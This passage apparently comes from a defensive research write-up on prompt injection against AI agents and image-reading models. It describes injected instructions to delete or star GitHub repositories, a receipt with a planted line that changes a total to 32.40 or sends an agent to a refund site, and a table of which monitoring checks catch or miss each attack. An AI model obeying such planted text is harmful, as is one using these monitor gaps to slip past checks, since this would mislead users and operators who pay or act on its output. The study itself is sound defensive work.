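Restricting an agent's permissions also limits what it can do for the user, and some tasks need exactly the permission that an attacker wants. In another NTBench task, a user asks an agent to star any of their software repositories that has no stars yet. One attack injects an instruction to delete the repository first, and another injects an instruction to star a different one. An agent without permission to delete repositories could not follow the first instruction. The second needs the same permission as the task itself, so removing that permission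 would make the task impossible. The payment of 51.0 instead of 50.0 is similar, since any sensible spending limit would allow both.

More seriously, restricting what a model can do doesn't protect the content of its answers. A model with no tools can still report 32.40, and the employer who believes it then pays the wrong amount. A doctor can likewise be misled by a report that a liver looks healthy. In both cases, the harmful action is taken by a person who is entitled to take it, so no rule about the model's permissions applies.

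The case for restricting the agent is very strong when the harm would come from its own action, but restriction doesn't help when the harm would come from someone relying on what the model wrote. Removing the browser stops form (d) of the receipt attack, but the operator still needs a way to check the total. That check only has to protect the few facts that people will act on, which for an expense claim may be one number, so it doesn't need to watch for every possible attack.

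### Five checks and four results

The table assumes that the planted line is in ordinary print, the model obeys it, and each check works as well as its design allows. Researchers have tested few of these combinations on images, so most cells are based on reasoning rather than measured rates.

| Check | (a) Advertisement, no total | (b) Correct total, then the address | (c) 32.40 instead of 23.40 | (d) Agent opens the refund site |
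|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer agree with the image? | Usually misses: the receipt really does carry the address | Misses: the total and the address are both on the receipt | Catches: an independent reading gives 23.40, unless the attacker also printed a false total | Misses: the address is on the receipt, and only a label for untrusted text would stop the action |
| Does it stay the same when the image is altered? | Misses: clear print survives the alterations, so every copy yields the advertisement | Misses: the added line survives in the same way | Misses: the instruction survives, and a tolerant comparison ignores two swapped digits anyway | Misses: the agent proposes the same address for every copy |
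| Does it depend on the user's question? | May catch: the advertisement may stay likely under other questions, unless the model then ignores the receipt | May catch, but only if the score covers the end of the answer, since the opening words are normal | Misses: a false total depends on the question as much as the true one | May catch: a second run without the user's task may propose the same site |
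| Does it serve the user's task? | Catches, if the monitor judges written answers: the user wanted a total | Catches, on the same condition: nobody asked for the address | Misses: a wrong total is still an answer to the question | Catches: finding a total doesn't require a visit to the site |
| Is it unsafe or unusual in form? | Catches by form: an unrequested address appears and the amount is missing | Catches by form, unless the answer names the company without giving an address | Misses: the answer is harmless and has the expected form | Catches by form: the tool call is rare for this kind of question and the domain is unfamiliar |
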